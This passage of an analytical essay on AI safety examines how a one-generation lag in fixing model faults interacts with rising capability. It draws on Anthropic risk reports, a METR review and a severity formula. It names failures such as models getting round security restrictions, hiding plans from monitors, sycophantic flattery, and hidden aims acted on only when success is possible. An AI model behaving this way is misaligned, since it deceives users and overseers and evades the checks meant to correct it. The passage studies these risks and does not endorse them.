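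Learning from public use also doesn't help with a model that causes harm before its release or is never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* states that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that misbehaviour during internal use could undermine safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Such a fault could both delay its own repair and spread to N+1. Barak also considers it risky for a single company without competitors to use its models only internally.

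Outsiders learn about such models late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. METR published that opinion on 5 November, 113 days later, which is longer than any gap between Opus releases from May 2025 to July 2026.

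### Better aligned and more dangerous

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how risk can rise even when a developer's fixes for earlier problems work. Anthropic judged the model to be the best-aligned it had released, but thought it posed more risk than any earlier one. The model was much better at software engineering and cyberattacks, which made it better at getting around restrictions, and people let it work with less supervision. A more capable model that behaved no worse would probably pose even more risk. Anthropic concluded that it had to improve its safeguards faster than before, because maintaining the existing ones would not keep the risk low.

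In the version of the assessment it published on 7 April, Anthropic said it believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it limited that claim to alignment failures like those it had already identified in Mythos Preview. In February, Anthropic had called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents.

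The severity formula shows why a constant lag becomes harder to tolerate as capability grows. If the harm doubles with each release and T is 1,000 times s, the harm from an unrepaired fault first exceeds T in N+10, so a developer with a lag of two releases must discover the fault by N+8. If the harm grows tenfold with each release, it reaches T in N+3, and with the same lag the developer must discover the fault by N+1.

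Growth at that rate would break sharply from gradual progress and make experience with earlier models less useful, but Anthropic doesn't rule out such breaks. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour as models scale up among the limitations of its assessment.

New faults can also do more harm in a stronger model. If the harm a model could do doubles with each release, safeguards must cut it to a half in N+1, a quarter in N+2 and an eighth in N+3 to keep the risk where it was in N. The risk will rise if safeguards block the same proportion of harm in each release, even if every known fix reaches the next model on schedule.

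### Which failures make the lag matter

| Effect of a one-generation lag | What the failure is like | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable | People can recover from the harm in every model released before the fix, or a patch reliably contains it | OpenAI's goblins, the flattery in GPT-4o |
| Dangerous | Earlier models show the fault, but it grows quickly and the fix misses a model in which it could be disastrous | Getting round security restrictions, hiding plans from monitors |
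| Irrelevant | No earlier model shows the fault, or none shows it in a form people can detect | Hidden aims that a model acts on only when it can succeed, a dangerous ability nobody expected |

Most of the faults that users complain about are tolerable in this sense. The goblins would have been harmless even if they had survived for ten releases. Flattery is more harmful, since it can encourage somebody to make a dangerous decision, but OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days. A tolerable fault can become dangerous if people start to use the model for more important work. For example, flattery would matter much more in a model that reviews safety research and tells the researchers what they want to hear.

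Getting round restrictions, as some models did in 2026, is the clearest example of a fault for which a lag could be dangerous. Those incidents were early and fairly mild warnings, but the same habit could do far more damage in a model that is better at hacking. So far developers have often been able to respond in post-training, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The lag would matter most if such repairs turned out to be superficial and a real fix required a new base model. It would also matter if a training error taught models to hide their plans, because each generation trained with the error might make the next fault harder to find.

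A shorter lag would not help with a failure that has no earlier case. A developer could train N+1 with fixes for every known problem in N and still be unprepared for what N+1 does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem with designing a space probe, which engineers can't test beforehand in the conditions that matter. Engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt because they have strong theories of how the probe will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares think no such theories exist for AI, and Bowman, although much more hopeful about the outcome, doesn't expect any soon.
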